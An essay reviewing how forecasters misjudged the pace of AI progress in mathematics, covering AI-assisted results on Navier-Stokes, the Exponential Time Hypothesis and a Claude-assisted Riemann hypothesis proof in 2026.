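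Most people expected the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer to settle. The Metaculus question *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) stopped taking forecasts in July 2025. At that time, Metaculus users expected the twin prime conjecture to be resolved in 2042 and the Riemann hypothesis in April 2044. They gave about a 25% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled by mid-2030. In a small Manifold market that year, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, "no proof" was priced at 86%, proof by people and AI together at 8%, and proof by AI at 3%.

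isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, asked who would solve the next problem rather than when. By late November 2025, 230 Metaculus users put the chance that it would be AI at 38%. Users of a related question expected that solution in September 2031.

### The signs before the wave

The easier problems were solved first. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of questions posed by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of these went from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine notes that people had solved some of them years before and nobody had noticed. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the questions on the list by late March 2026. By then, three AI models had also solved one of the open research problems that Epoch AI added to FrontierMath in February.

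The clearest numerical warning was the rise in the best score on the ordinary FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, from 2% to 94% in less than two years.

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the turning point to mid-May 2026. That month an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems on ten research problems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that seven of the ten received a passing grade across four systems. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. OpenAI said each solution had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried.

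Other evidence suggested slower progress. In early 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that AI's abilities might stay uneven. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* on results that cast doubt on AI's promise for the equations of fluid flow, the subject of another Millennium problem. By August AI had solved only 3 of FrontierMath's 50 open problems, and Understanding AI reported that, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, attempts on the Millennium problems had failed. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that month that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, but that the value of AI's contributions was hard to measure.

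Mathematicians at their international congress that summer were already taking the change seriously. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes one person at the congress as saying that AI would very shortly become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do.

### From fluid flow to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI solved the fluid problem on 8 September, three months after Howlett's article. It showed that a smooth flow under the Navier-Stokes equations can "blow up", becoming infinitely fast or violent in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the result as massive but controversial.

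On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Grossman (2026) notes in *Mathslopapocalypse* that OpenAI had retracted three of them and revised 14 within a day. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lipton and Regan had wrongly expected to be refuted in 2021. Anthropic said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for its refutation on 16 October with no human input. Many proofs that particular computing problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard.

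On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day.

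djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. The previous record was four in a year. The 34 years from 1992 to 2025 had brought fewer than 32 in total, so the half-year was worth more than 34 years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' scale that is at least a moderate discontinuity. A single proof can settle several famous problems at once, which makes the count look somewhat larger than the number of separate discoveries. But djbinder found no sign that AI had only picked off questions that a counterexample can settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

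### Direction without size

Many people had foreseen that AI would get better at research mathematics, but the dates they forecast were almost all too late. Counting Navier-Stokes as a success, the panel's forecast of 20% by 2030 scores 0.64. Its forecast of 60% by 2040 scores 0.16, but a forecast with that deadline gave little warning about 2026. In March 2025, Litt bet at three-to-one odds that AI could not write a paper worthy of a top journal by 2030. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

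Forecasters reacted slowly even as problems were being solved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in July 2026 Metaculus users still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, after Navier-Stokes and OpenAI's 372 problems, they expected it in 2035. Some had probably not updated their old entries, so active forecasters may have expected a slightly earlier date. Häggström notes that in October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050.

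Claude gave a 0.05% chance that a proof would appear within 40 days, for a Brier score of 0.999. When shown the result, it concluded that its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since someone might have asked it because the proof already existed. Forecasters had the same difficulty with AlphaGo in 2015.

After the proof, forecasters seem to have overcorrected. In one week, traders on a real-money market raised the odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the new price an overreaction. He also thought the odds for 2030 and 2035 were still too low.

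Two forecasts, one about a company and one about a prize, did well for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. In early 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was at 3%, which looks accurate only because Anthropic found the first proof. In about June, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* was at 3% for 2026, but it required an official award, which can come years after a proof.

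A steady improvement in ability could have produced much of the wave. Suppose, as an invented example, that the difficulty of famous problems follows a bell curve and that AI's ability rises by one standard deviation every six months. When AI is two standard deviations below the average problem, it can solve 2% of them. Six months later it can solve 16%, and after another six months, 50%. Someone counting solved problems would see very few at first and then, within a year, half of them solved. Forecasting that rise would require knowing how hard the unsolved problems were, and nobody knew.

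Companies also chose when to publish. OpenAI released its 372 results on one day, although its models must have found them over a longer period. In Alpöge's timeline, the advances that led to the Riemann proof began with another result OpenAI announced the same day, and ended on 16 November. An outsider could not have known about one of the main steps before October.

### Which view mathematics supports

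The view that predicted advances arrive late fits this record worst. Sceptics were right about each year until 2025, but then AI reached olympiad gold and solved two Millennium problems sooner than nearly all the registered forecasts implied. Extrapolation worked better, since anyone who followed FrontierMath, the Erdős problems and the olympiad through 2025 had good reason to expect important results soon, and strong reason by June 2026. But no forecast discussed here used those trends to predict anything like 32 famous problems in six months. The evidence favours Yudkowsky's view on the size and date of the jump, although he too had thought olympiad gold unlikely.

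Mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields because a machine can check a proof. Alpöge's explanation of his proof exceeds 250,000 pages, which no referee could read, yet mathematicians could confirm the result in a day. Checking also makes a low success rate affordable, because a company can discard the failures. Understanding AI guessed in August that AI solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. At $2,000 an attempt, that would come to between $40,000 and $200,000 for each solved problem. A driverless taxi or a medical treatment that worked 5% of the time would be useless. Yudkowsky thinks the methods will carry over to anything people can definitely test, including AI research. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic likewise concerned well-specified tasks.

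The amount of human help also matters when extrapolating from the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but argues AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge says he chose the line of attack and Claude far outpaced him near the end. Other recent results, such as Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, needed less help.

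Publishing a proof also avoids the delays of deploying a product, though its effects outside mathematics may take much longer to appear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.
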